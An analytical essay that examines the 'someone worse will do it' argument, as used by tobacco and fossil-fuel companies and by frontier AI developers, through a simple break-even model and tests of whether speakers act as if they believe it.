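# "If we stop, someone worse will do it": the replacement claim in tobacco, oil and frontier AI

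## What the claim says and when it would be true

The replacement claim is the argument that if one supplier of something harmful stopped, a less careful one would fill the gap, so stopping would not help or would do harm. Companies and governments make it when critics ask them to give up a profitable activity. Critics of the Australian coal trade call it the "drug dealer's defence", according to The Conversation's *Why the drug dealer's defence doesn't work for exporting coal*. Economists who study it in the laboratory call it the replacement excuse.

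André Calantzopoulos, then chief executive of the cigarette maker Philip Morris International, wrote in PMI's *Open Response to Letter of 14 September 2017* (2017) that if the company's brands vanished, competitors "would quickly step in to meet demand". Anthony Albanese, then Australia's opposition leader, said in InDaily's *Cutting coal exports won't help environment* (2020) that other exporters would replace Australian coal and that theirs "will produce higher emissions". Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", their company, Anthropic, thinks it better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

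In each case the speaker is the incumbent, and whoever would step in is the replacer. The full argument needs four assertions, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest:

1. Others would fill the gap.
2. They would behave worse than the incumbent.
3. The incumbent's taking part adds no harm of its own.
4. No agreement binding everyone is within reach.

Calantzopoulos made only the first of these claims, and did not say that a rival's cigarette is deadlier than his own. Albanese made the first two, and so did Askell and colleagues. The other two usually go unspoken, though the argument needs them as well. A company that speeds up a race by joining it has to count the harm from that acceleration as well as the harm it does directly. And if everyone could stop together, the fact that a unilateral stop (one company or country halting with no assurance that others will) would fail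 is a better reason to work for a joint stop than to carry on as before.

### Weak and strong forms

The claim has a weak form, that stopping changes nothing, and a strong form, that stopping makes things worse. Speakers switch between the two, sometimes within a sentence. InDaily reported that Peter Dutton, then a minister in Australia's conservative government, said ending coal exports "means emissions will go up, so there's no benefit to the environment". He started from the strong form but drew only the weak conclusion. Albanese moved from the weak form to the strong one, saying first that global emissions would not fall and then that they would rise.

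If the weak form is true, it removes one reason for stopping but gives no reason to continue beyond what the incumbent earns. The strong form gives a reason to continue even at a loss. It also implies, though people who use it rarely say so, that an exporter whose coal actually displaces dirtier coal should mine more of it for the sake of the climate.

The weak form also fails easily. If the replacer is exactly as harmful as the incumbent, "nothing changes" is true only if others replace all of the incumbent's output. Philip Morris International put its customers at about 150 million smokers, so if even 5% of them quit when their brand disappeared, 7.5 million people would stop smoking.

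### The break-even share

Let h be the harm the incumbent does with each unit it supplies, and k the harm the replacer does with each unit. Let r be the replacement share, meaning the fraction of the incumbent's withdrawn output that others would make up, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For every unit the incumbent gives up, the world is spared h and takes on r × k. Stopping therefore reduces harm when

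r × k < h, or equivalently r < h/k.

The break-even share is h/k. If a larger share is replaced, stopping does more harm than continuing. The break-even share falls as the conduct gap widens, where the conduct gap is how much more harm the replacer does than the incumbent for the same output.

If the replacer is 25% more harmful per unit, k is 1.25 times h and the break-even share is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The strong form is then true only if others replace more than 80% of what the incumbent withdraws. With full replacement, harm rises by 25%. With 60% replacement, it falls by 25%, even though each replacement unit is more harmful than the one it replaced. Showing that the competition is worse is therefore not enough to establish the strong form.

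| Replacer's harm per unit, compared with the incumbent's | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| The same | 100% |
| 10% more | 91% |
| 25% more | 80% |
| Twice as much | 50% |
| Ten times as much | 10% |

If the replacer is no worse than the incumbent, the strong form is false whatever the replacement share. If several replacers would step in, k is the average of their values, weighted by how much each would supply. The weighting matters for cigarettes because Calantzopoulos expected both lawful and illicit sellers to step in.

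The term r counts only the output that replacers would add because the incumbent stopped. Suppose a careless company will build a dangerous system whatever the incumbent does. Then the incumbent's own system prevents nothing, r is zero, and staying adds a second risk to the first. So r includes what someone worse would do "instead" of the incumbent, but not what they would do "anyway". Powerful AI that is "coming regardless" appears to be a case of "anyway", so a defender has to argue that staying does good by some other route. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does this when it warns that, if a careful developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace".

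The formula is also hard to apply to AI because AI development has no unit comparable to a tonne of coal or a pack of cigarettes. The nearest equivalent is to let h and k stand for the expected harm from having one developer or another in a given position at the frontier. The conduct gap could then be very wide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that the danger depends heavily on who builds the systems and how. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives as examples the safeguards a developer installs, how carefully it trains a model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. If a replacer were ten times as dangerous, the strong form would need only a little over 10% replacement. But nobody can measure that factor of ten as they can measure the carbon in coal.

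Timing also matters. If a replacer fills the gap two years later, r may well end up at 1, but those two years could still be very valuable. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend). Amodei was arguing for a coordinated slowdown, but if delay is that valuable, a unilateral stop that delays the frontier at all deserves some credit, even when replacement is eventually complete.

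### Harm from taking part

So far we have counted only the harm from the incumbent's own product. By staying in business, the incumbent also does harm through advertising that brings in new customers, lobbying against rules, and speeding up the race among rivals. Let s be the harm from these side effects per unit of the incumbent's output. (The incumbent also enlarges the market by keeping prices down, but r already includes that effect, so s leaves it out.) The harm from staying is now h + s per unit, and the break-even share becomes (h + s)/k.

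If the replacer is still 25% worse, side effects equal to a tenth of h raise the break-even share from 80% to 88%. Side effects equal to a quarter of h raise it to 100%, and above that the strong form is false even if others replace everything. In general, the break-even share reaches 100% when the side effects equal the conduct gap.

Staying can also do good, which makes s smaller or even negative. A careful AI company may do safety research that it could not do from outside, or set an example that rivals follow. If that good were worth a quarter of h, the break-even share in the same example would drop to 60%. Most of the dispute over AI companies is about whether s is positive or negative, which is much harder to establish than coal quality.

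Stopping may also change the odds of an agreement, which would affect the result. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes this argument against Amodei, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the effort is serious, and then negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, development would resume, as slowly as possible without losing to China.

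Suppose that staying offers no chance of an agreement, and that stopping offers a 20% chance of one that would leave no replacer. The expected harm after a stop is then 0.8 × r × k. With a replacer 25% worse, the break-even share rises from 80% to 100%, so the chance of an agreement fully offsets the replacer's worse conduct. If the 20% chance instead exists only while the company stays, the break-even share falls to 64%, which strengthens the case for staying. Lifland's fallback also limits the damage from a stop that fails, because the company could resume.

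### Signs that the speaker believes it

None of these quantities is easy to observe, and the speaker usually profits when the claim is accepted. It therefore helps to ask whether the incumbent acts as if it believes the claim. The argument implies four tests of sincerity.

One test of the claim is whether the speaker backs rules that bind everyone. An incumbent that would stop if not for a worse replacer should welcome a rule that removes the replacer, while one that wants to keep selling will find fault with each rule as it comes up. Amodei has proposed laws covering every frontier AI company (a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO backs global AI pause if China agrees* (2026) reports that he also supports a complete pause, but only under a verifiable global agreement that includes China. A speaker risks little by supporting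 a rule that is unlikely to pass, so support counts for more when the rule is close to adoption or when the speaker spends money or goodwill on getting it through.

The strong form of the claim rests on the conduct gap, so a speaker who believes it should make sacrifices to be more careful. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay that may be an example. It counts as such a sacrifice if caution was the reason for it, but companies also run late for ordinary reasons.

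It matters whether the speaker says in advance what would make it stop, because the claim depends on facts about replacers, and those facts can change. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", but outsiders cannot check when that condition has been met. A stated trigger that they could check is worth more. Anthropic's scaling policy goes part of the way by naming circumstances, such as a clear lead over competitors, in which the company would delay until it could make a strong case for safety.

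Another test is whether the speaker accepts the same excuse from rivals. If every company in a market says that its rivals are worse, at least one of them is wrong. A speaker who condemns a competitor for building, but defends its own building with the replacement claim, should explain how its conduct differs, preferably in a way that an outsider can audit. The excuse can also spread. When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in 2026, the research organisation GovAI worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's reasoning could have that effect even if it was sound.

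All four tests help establish whether a speaker believes the replacement claim, but the claim may be true or false either way. A coal minister who wants the royalties and has never looked at a trade model may still be right that Indonesia would supply the customer. A sincere speaker may also be wrong, and laboratory work suggests that the error is likely to be an overestimate of r. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports a series of experiments on whether people use "if I don't do it, someone else will" to justify self-interested acts. The data are consistent with a clear social norm limiting the excuse. Danzer and Holzmann found that having such an excuse shaped participants' beliefs about how common selfish behaviour is and reduced the moral burden of selfish consumption. A belief about how many others would do the same is, in effect, an estimate of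 r. Company boards are not experimental subjects, but these findings are a reason to discount an incumbent's own estimate of r, even an honest one.

### What would count as evidence

Each assertion needs a different kind of outside evidence. For whether others would fill the gap, the evidence includes economic models of how buyers and sellers respond to price (the supply and demand elasticities) and past cases in which supply was cut off, such as China's ban on Australian coal. The University of Queensland's *What lessons can Australia learn from China's coal import bans?* reports that Australia's coal exports to China fell to almost nothing from late 2020, but Chinese coal use did not drop because China bought more from Indonesia and elsewhere. This is good evidence that a buyer can switch suppliers quickly. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a seller stops, because Australian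 mines could still sell to other countries. If the mines had stopped selling altogether, less coal would have reached the world market, the price would have risen, and other producers would have replaced only part of the lost supply.

For coal, whether the replacer would behave worse can partly be measured, because a chemist can compare the emissions from two coals for the same energy. As prime minister, Albanese said that replacement coal was likely to produce higher emissions "because of the quality of our product", and The Echo's *Is Australia's coal more greenhouse gas friendly than other coal?* (2022) set out to check his claim. AI companies can be compared using incident records, tests of safeguards and audits, but these describe the developers that exist today, and the replacer in the argument may be one that has yet to catch up.

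Harm from taking part is the hardest to establish because doing so requires a comparison with a market or race the incumbent never entered. The usable evidence is indirect: lobbying records, advertising aimed at new customers, rivals' release dates before and after a launch, and competitors' statements when they loosen their own rules.

The evidence on whether an agreement is within reach is political and can change within days. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period in September 2026. That makes it harder for any of them to argue that the others would never agree. But the endorsements don't bind them to a slower pace, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) warned that putting it into practice would be harder. China's position is less clear. Amodei's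 essay that month proposed coordination with authoritarian governments, and it also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed the plan. Because that plan came with export controls, its rejection is weak evidence of how China would respond to a different one.

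## What tobacco, oil and coal defenders said, and how they acted

Philip Morris once answered objections to its cigarettes differently, by promising to stop selling them if they turned out to be harmful. In 1954, a vice president of the American company said that if it had any thought or knowledge that it was harming its customers, "we would stop business tomorrow". *If Philip Morris is serious about a "smoke-free future"*, a statement by the American anti-smoking group Truth Initiative, quotes this alongside 1997 testimony in which the chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, said he would "shut it down instantly" on evidence that smoking causes lung cancer.

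Both men said in advance what would make the company stop, which is one of the tests of sincerity. The company no longer disputes the harm. In his 2017 letter for PMI, the international business that separated from its American parent in 2008, Calantzopoulos wrote that burning tobacco creates most of the harmful compounds associated with smoking-related disease. PMI was still selling cigarettes, and its reason now was that other companies would sell them if it stopped.

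### Tobacco: mostly the weak form

Tobacco Reporter's *PMI chief says goals aligned* describes Calantzopoulos's reply to 122 health organisations that wanted PMI to stop selling cigarettes immediately. He put the company's share of the world market at about 15%, and expected "short-term turmoil" while competitors took over that share. He saw "no benefit to society" in stopping overnight.

The 15% figure includes China, where a state monopoly sells almost all the cigarettes. Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris International*, a profile by researchers at the University of Bath, puts the company's 2025 share at about 23% of the market outside China and 40% in Western Europe. The other sellers must raise their output by about 18% to replace a seller with 15% of a market, and by two-thirds to replace one with 40%. They might well manage the larger increase, but it would take longer, and some smokers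 could quit in the meantime.

PMI's managers have repeated the argument ever since. In Sustainable Brands' *Philip Morris International is Quitting Smoking*, Jennifer Motles, who worked on sustainability at the company, said "others would simply fill that demand". In a 2019 open letter in Diplomatic Courier, Calantzopoulos suggested that "why do we not stop" was perhaps the wrong question, and that people should ask when smokers will stop buying. Expose Tobacco's *Has PMI Unsmoked the World* reports that a year later PMI's managing director for sub-Saharan Africa said ending sales would create a niche for "competitors and illicit traders".

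In a video on a late-2025 copy of Philip Morris International's homepage, Nevena Crljenko, a vice president, asks whether people would stop using phones if Apple stopped making iPhones. Crljenko adds that illicit products flooded the market when Bhutan banned tobacco and when South Africa suspended sales during the Covid-19 pandemic. But those bans removed every lawful seller at once, so how smugglers responded is only weak evidence of what lawful rivals would do if one company left.

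Almost all of this is the weak form. Motles came closer to the strong form in Fortune's *The CSO of the world's largest tobacco company doesn't smoke* (2023), where she said that a cigarette company willing to give up cigarettes was "absolutely" better than one that only planned to keep selling them. Her claim is about what PMI will do later, since its cigarettes today are no safer than a rival's. Illicit traders are more plausibly worse replacements, though probably more because of their low prices and sales to children than because of the smoke.

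### Coal and oil: the cleaner producer

Australian politicians have used the strong form for at least a decade. In October 2015 Malcolm Turnbull, then prime minister, said that ending coal exports would not reduce global emissions "one iota", and would arguably increase them because Australian coal was generally cleaner. NSW Mining, an industry body, went further in *Mainstream political leaders acknowledge advantages of Australian coal exports for global energy* (2015), arguing that the more New South Wales coal replaced lower-quality coal from elsewhere, the lower global emissions would be.

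The nickname "drug dealer's defence" comes from the fact that when police arrest one dealer, another soon takes their place. ACF, an Australian conservation group, used the nickname to criticise the government's argument when it defended a large new coal mine in court.

Albanese first made the weak form of the claim. The New Daily's *'I don't see a contradiction'* (2019) quotes him saying that if Australia stopped exporting, "the coal would come from a different place". Within weeks he was also saying the replacement coal would be dirtier. According to The Conversation, he later told The Australian that policies that replaced Australian resources with "less clean" ones would raise global emissions.

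Sarah Ferguson questioned the conduct gap when she interviewed Albanese for the ABC in July 2022 (*Television interview*, official transcript). Citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, she put the difference between Australian coal and other coal at not much more than 1%. With a gap of 1%, the break-even share is 99%, so the strong form holds only if other suppliers replace almost every lost tonne. Albanese did not defend the gap but answered with the weak form, that "there would be a replacement", and cited China's continued coal use after it stopped buying from Australia.

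The Echo found only limited evidence for his claim about quality. Lower-quality coal can make a power station less efficient, but the station's age and technology also significantly affect its emissions. ANU's *Australia's energy exports increase global greenhouse emissions, not decrease them* points out that gas, nuclear power and renewables would replace some of the lost coal.

Australian ministers also describe the trade differently when they speak to the coal industry. In *Coal Australia Industry Dinner*, a 2026 speech, Chisholm, the assistant minister for resources, said that Queensland supplies about 40% of the world's exports of metallurgical coal, which is used to make steel. He said Vietnam and Indonesia "will rely heavily" on Australian supplies. He had reason to flatter his hosts, but other exporters could not easily replace a country that supplies two-fifths of a traded commodity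 to customers who depend on it. His remarks are easier to reconcile with the replacement claim for thermal coal, which is burned in power stations, because Indonesia is a large exporter of it.

Oil producers have claimed several conduct gaps. Norwegian governments and Equinor, the state-controlled oil company, stress that Norway's fields emit less per barrel than most. That is true, but extraction accounts for little of a barrel's emissions. Extracting a barrel releases roughly 8 kilograms of carbon dioxide in Norway and perhaps twice that on average worldwide, while burning it releases about 430 kilograms wherever it came from. On those figures, a replacement barrel emits about 2% more in total, and the break-even share is about 98%.

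The Canadian writer Ezra Levant defended the oil sands in *Ethical Oil* (2010) by arguing that oil from a democracy is better than oil from governments that abuse their citizens. Peter Kent took up the phrase "ethical oil" when he became Canada's environment minister in 2011. The conduct gap here could be very wide, since it concerns human rights and who receives the money. The argument is a serious reply to people who worry about oil revenue reaching dictators, but it doesn't answer those who object to the emissions. Defenders of the oil sands had a weak case on carbon because the crude takes an unusual amount of energy to extract.

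Shell has used the weak form of the replacement claim. In 2021, after a Dutch court ordered the company to cut its emissions, its chief executive, Ben van Beurden, argued that if Shell stopped selling petrol and diesel, drivers would fill up at other companies' stations and the world would be no better off.

### Taxes, plain packs and bans

Van Beurden and Calantzopoulos were both describing a company that stops alone. Their objection doesn't apply to taxes, plain-packaging laws and bans, because these cover their lawful rivals too.

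PMI often opposed tobacco regulation. Truth Initiative says the company lobbied against higher tobacco taxes, graphic health warnings and advertising bans, and sued over laws in Australia and Uruguay. According to Tobacco Tactics, a leaked company document from 2013 showed 161 lobbyists working against a revision of the European Union's rules on tobacco products. They planned to amend or delay the proposal and to "block" measures such as plain packaging. In Australia, tobacco companies set up what looked like a grassroots movement of shopkeepers against plain packs, and PMI's local director of corporate affairs played a critical part in running it.

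The clearest mismatch between what companies said and how they acted is in advertising. Tobacco companies have long said that their advertisements move smokers between brands without creating new smokers. If that were true, a ban on all cigarette advertising would save the industry a lot of money, and the market leader would have the least to lose from frozen market shares. Yet in 2020, according to Expose Tobacco, PMI's Indonesian subsidiary asked an official in Bali to revoke a ban on outdoor cigarette advertising. PMI also funded a campaign against a Swiss ban on tobacco advertising. The company can reply that it needs advertising to tell smokers about alternatives, but that explains its Swiss campaign better than its request in Bali, which concerned cigarette advertising.

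The best evidence on the other side comes from Jacek Olczak, who succeeded Calantzopoulos as chief executive. Olczak said that the British government should ban cigarettes within ten years, and "the sooner it happens, the better it is for everyone" (Morris, 2021, *CEO of tobacco giant Philip Morris calls for ban on cigarettes*). Such a ban would apply to every lawful seller and take Marlboro off the British market, so a company that only wanted an excuse for selling cigarettes would be unlikely to ask for it.

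Truth Initiative had already said it would believe PMI only if the company supported the taxes and restrictions it was fighting and stopped marketing cigarettes. Fortune (2018) reported critics' older complaint that tobacco companies had sold "light" and low-tar cigarettes as safer when they were not. Olczak's timing was also convenient, because the government had already set out to make the country smoke-free by 2030 and PMI was trying to buy Vectura, a British pharmaceutical company, over the objections of lawmakers and health groups.

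A better test came when Britain moved to ban shops from ever selling tobacco to people born after a set date. Tobacco Tactics reports that PMI threatened legal action in 2023. PMI's British affiliate, Philip Morris Limited, told Parliament in *Tobacco and Vapes Bill* (2025) that it was "not opposed" to further restrictions on tobacco that people burn. But it wanted lawmakers to exempt heated tobacco, which a device warms without burning, and it opposed the bill's ban on advertising vapes and other nicotine products.

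Being "not opposed" falls well short of campaigning for a ban, though it is much less hostile than PMI's earlier record. The exemption has a public health justification, since a smoker who cannot buy heated tobacco may go on smoking. It also suits PMI commercially. *Creating a smoke-free future* (Manzoni, 2026), an interview with Olczak, reports that PMI's smoke-free products tend to earn higher margins than its cigarettes, partly because governments tax them less. A law against cigarettes that spared heated tobacco would hit the main product of PMI's rivals and leave PMI's most promising one on sale, so a company in its position would want that law whether it cared about public health or only about profit.

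### Counting illicit cigarettes

Once a law binds every legal seller, only illegal sellers can replace them. The industry's case against taxes and bans therefore relies heavily on the size of the illicit trade, which Philip Morris International (PMI) pays the accounting firm KPMG to estimate each year. PMI's *Illicit Cigarettes in European Union at Highest Level Since 2015* put the trade at 38.9 billion cigarettes in 2024, or 9.2% of consumption, and blamed "steep and abrupt tax increases" for making the problem worse. PMI's *Counterfeit Cigarettes Drive EU Illicit Market Above 10%* (2026) reported a further rise of more than 7% in 2025.

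*Parallel tobacco markets* (2026), a critique by the Finnish anti-smoking organisation Suomen ASH, notes that the latest study appeared while the EU was debating its rules on tobacco products and tobacco taxes. The timing doesn't make the study's numbers wrong, but when Gallagher and colleagues reviewed the published assessments of industry data for the journal *Tobacco Control* in 2019, they found that industry figures were usually higher than independent estimates. Assessors often complained that surveys of discarded packs sampled too heavily in cities and that outsiders could not check the methods.

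Even an accurate count of the illicit share of a market would not settle the argument, because it does not measure what share of lost legal sales smugglers replace. Suppose a tax rise cuts legal sales by 100 packs and illegal sales rise by 40. The replacement share is 40%, and people smoke 60 fewer packs, whether smugglers had 5% of the market to begin with or 25%. To show that a tax is useless, the industry would have to show that illegal sales rise by as much as legal sales fall.

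Publicity from Philip Morris International (PMI) is also hard to reconcile with Crljenko's view that where there is demand "there will be a supply". PMI reported that illicit consumption fell in 2024 by as much as 30% in Greece and Ukraine, and that it also fell in Bulgaria, Italy and Portugal. Smokers in those countries still wanted cheap cigarettes. PMI also recommends strict enforcement, which makes sense only if governments can limit the share of legal sales that illegal sales replace.

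The industry's case is stronger in Australia. When members of the New South Wales parliament asked what evidence showed that price was the main driver of illicit sales, Philip Morris Limited (2026), the Australian company, pointed to the rise in tobacco excise from $0.95 a cigarette in August 2020 to more than $1.50 in March 2026. The fact that excise and illicit sales rose together is weak evidence that one caused the other. But Australian officials have put the illegal share of the tobacco market at around half, and a government that taxes cigarettes this heavily without policing the shops should expect many smokers to buy illegal ones.

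Cigarette companies have also been involved in the illicit trade they warn about. In 2004 PMI agreed to pay the European Community and several member states about $1.25 billion over 12 years and to accept controls on its supply chain. The settlement ended litigation over smuggling, and PMI admitted no liability. In 2008 Imperial Tobacco Canada and Rothmans, Benson & Hedges pleaded guilty to an offence connected with contraband. Exported Canadian cigarettes had been coming back across the American border untaxed. The two companies agreed to pay a combined total of up to C$1.15 billion in fines and civil settlements. PMI partly owned Rothmans, Benson & Hedges at the time and soon took full ownership.

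A smuggler who sells genuine Marlboros depends on PMI for stock, and so cannot replace PMI if it stops making them. Most of the cases behind the settlements date from the 1990s, however. This argument against the replacement claim is also weaker for counterfeiters, who supplied nearly 10 billion cigarettes in France alone in 2025, by KPMG's estimate. If PMI stopped, they would only need to change the name on the pack to keep selling.

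### What PMI gave up

Another test is whether the speaker makes a sacrifice. Olczak told Manzoni that PMI had not built a cigarette factory in ten years and had opened 16 manufacturing centres for smoke-free products. Those products brought in more than 40% of its revenue by mid-2025, up from almost nothing a decade earlier. The business has really changed, but smoke-free products have higher margins, so it is hard to call the change a sacrifice.

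Expose Tobacco's *Broken Promise* says Philip Morris International (PMI) pledged to cut its annual sales from more than 700 billion cigarettes to fewer than 550 billion by 2025. Much of that cut would have come from a general decline, because cigarette sales outside China had been falling since 2008. *Analysis of Philip Morris International's 'aspirational' target* used three statistical models of shipments from 2008 to 2023 to test whether the trend changed after PMI announced the target in 2020. Tobacco Tactics reports that the Bath group found the target conservative but still expected shipments to stay 10% above it. PMI dropped the target in 2023. In 2025 it shipped 624 billion cigarettes and other products that burn tobacco, about 13% more than it had planned.

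PMI also kept advertising cigarettes. In 2017, Calantzopoulos cited its marketing budget as a sign of seriousness, because 30% of spending went to smoke-free products that made up only 4% of sales volume. The other 70% still went to promoting and selling cigarettes. In 2026 the company was running a new global Marlboro campaign on billboards and television. Any smokers this spending recruits or keeps are among the side effects of staying in the business.

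PMI gives another reason for continuing, mainly to investors. In its 2023 annual report it wrote that a competitive position in cigarettes would help it speed up the move away from them, and two years later it called cigarettes and similar products "vital" to that transition. If cigarette profits pay for the alternatives, PMI has a motive to keep selling even where no rival would take its place. Corporate Accountability's *Philip Morris International still built on addiction* (2026) argues that PMI depends on cigarettes for a simpler reason, that Marlboro remains the core of its business.

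PMI has not always applied its excuse to rivals. Sustainable Brands' *10 Burning Questions* describes a representative of another tobacco company congratulating Motles after a talk in 2018. Motles replied, "When are you going to commit to stop selling cigarettes?" That company could have answered, as Motles did for PMI, that others would fill the demand. But she was asking for a commitment to stop eventually, which PMI says it has made.

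### Coal, oil and rules for everyone

Turnbull said that stopping Australian exports would not help when he rejected a global moratorium on coal mines. The president of Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific nation, had asked all countries to stop opening and expanding them. Under such an agreement, no other country could open a new mine to take Australia's place, so the replacement claim did not apply. Turnbull answered as if the president had asked Australia alone to end its exports. The opposition leader, Bill Shorten, also rejected the moratorium.

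Ferguson put a similar point to Albanese in 2022, asking whether the United Nations wanted Australia to join a global movement away from coal. Albanese replied that Australia was already doing so through its target of cutting emissions by 43%, and that the UN counts emissions where they occur. Under that rule, the target excludes emissions from Australian coal burned abroad. Earlier in the interview, Albanese had said that halting new export projects would have a "devastating impact" on the economy. That is a serious reason not to stop, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone else would replace the coal.

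Norway does better. It has taxed carbon dioxide from offshore oil and gas production since 1991, so its producers have paid for some of the difference they claim between their conduct and their competitors'. The tax doesn't cover the much larger emissions from burning the oil abroad.

Large oil companies have often supported a carbon price most strongly when none was likely. ExxonMobil had endorsed a carbon tax for years. In 2021, Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, secretly filmed ExxonMobil lobbyist Keith McCoy saying that the tax was not going to happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. Darren Woods, the chief executive, said the comments did not represent ExxonMobil's position. BP also favoured carbon pricing in general, but in 2018 it spent about $13 million to help defeat a Washington State ballot measure for a carbon fee, calling the measure badly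 designed. Some companies do object to a bill because of its details, and BP went on to support the cap-and-trade law that the state passed in 2021.

In 2015 the leaders of four oil sands companies stood beside Alberta's premier, Rachel Notley, as she announced a carbon price and a limit on the industry's emissions. The limit was 100 million tonnes a year when the oil sands emitted about 70 million, so their emissions could still grow by more than 40%. The producers later fought the Canadian federal government's proposal for a cap that would have required real cuts across the oil and gas industry.

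## How frontier AI companies have justified building

OpenAI's founders made the replacement claim before they had a company, whereas cigarette and oil companies took it up to defend existing businesses. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and Tech Emails, an archive of technology industry correspondence, lists it with others from the case.

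Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Google was going to keep building whatever Altman did, so a new lab could not replace it. The new lab could only change how Google behaved or be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most paid work. Being first helps only if the winner can then restrain everyone else, and the founders did write as though it could. In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". The next year two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk to object to terms that would have given him control of OpenAI. They said they shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship", and they applied the same argument to Musk, within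 two years of founding OpenAI to keep AI out of one man's hands.

Altman's first email also promised that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", which is what someone who fears a careless rival should want. A month later, though, he told Musk he would hold back an open letter on regulation until the lab was under way, which meant entering the race before asking for rules. Perhaps he thought people would listen more closely to someone who was building the technology.

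### The promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

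The promise follows from the replacement claim, since a company that builds only because the alternative is worse has no reason to continue once a good alternative is about to succeed. None of the cigarette or oil companies discussed above made a similar promise. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited the promise as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome, along with a cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI gave up when it restructured in 2025.

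But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious, and people who start an AI company because they distrust the existing ones are unlikely to find one they trust. OpenAI came closest to standing aside in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and then approached Anthropic about a merger. The talks produced no deal, and Altman returned within days. The directors had acted because they had lost confidence in him, and they did not publicly invoke the charter.

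OpenAI issued new principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported that they no longer included the promise to step aside. The old charter, which contains the promise, was still on the company's website in June, so it is unclear whether OpenAI considers the promise withdrawn. OpenAI's *Our principles* commits the company to being transparent about "when, how, and why" its principles change. Altman had hinted at the reasoning in an April blog post that compared AGI to a "ring of power". He wrote that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that "no one" has the ring. On that view, no single project would win, so OpenAI would have no one to step aside for. The view also greatly weakens his 2015 reason for starting the company, which was that it mattered who built AGI first.

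### Each company distrusts an earlier one

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over how far they trusted OpenAI's leaders on safety. "Core Views on AI Safety", which Anthropic published in March 2023, argues that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to work on. That takes an organisation that can afford to train them and cares about safety. This reason for building does not depend on the replacement claim. Anthropic admitted that building such models could speed up AI. It also said that if the safety problem turned out to be insoluble, it would gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems.

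By January 2026 Anthropic was relying directly on the replacement claim. The constitution it wrote for its Claude models calls the company's strategy a bet, based on the assumption that powerful AI is coming regardless. In the same document, Anthropic concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. This grants that a joint slowdown would be better, so the company's justification depends heavily on its assertion that no agreement is within reach.

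Amodei also argues that if Anthropic builds carefully, other companies will copy its methods and compete with it on safety, so the total risk will be lower "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He calls this approach a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes the argument's main difficulty, which is that a company has the most influence when it is in front, and being in front accelerates the field.

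Two of OpenAI's co-founders also started their own AI companies. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and was accusing it of training its chatbot to be politically correct when he launched xAI in 2023. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but did not think a pause was realistic, so he would try to build it well. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and promised to insulate its work from "short-term commercial pressures". He named no rival, but he seems to have been commenting on OpenAI, which he had just left.

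Each of these founders may have been right about the company he distrusted. But DeepMind kept building after OpenAI was founded, and OpenAI kept building after Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence were founded, so each new company added another developer. The argument can also be repeated indefinitely, since every new company can be cited as the careless rival that justifies starting the next.

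Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the premise. He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He also points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and the fear that someone careless will set the pace makes more sense from a company that is behind.

### From founding story to safety policy

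In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that seemed to restrict its development of new models. The policy set safeguards for each level of capability, and according to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. In May 2025 Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such measures.

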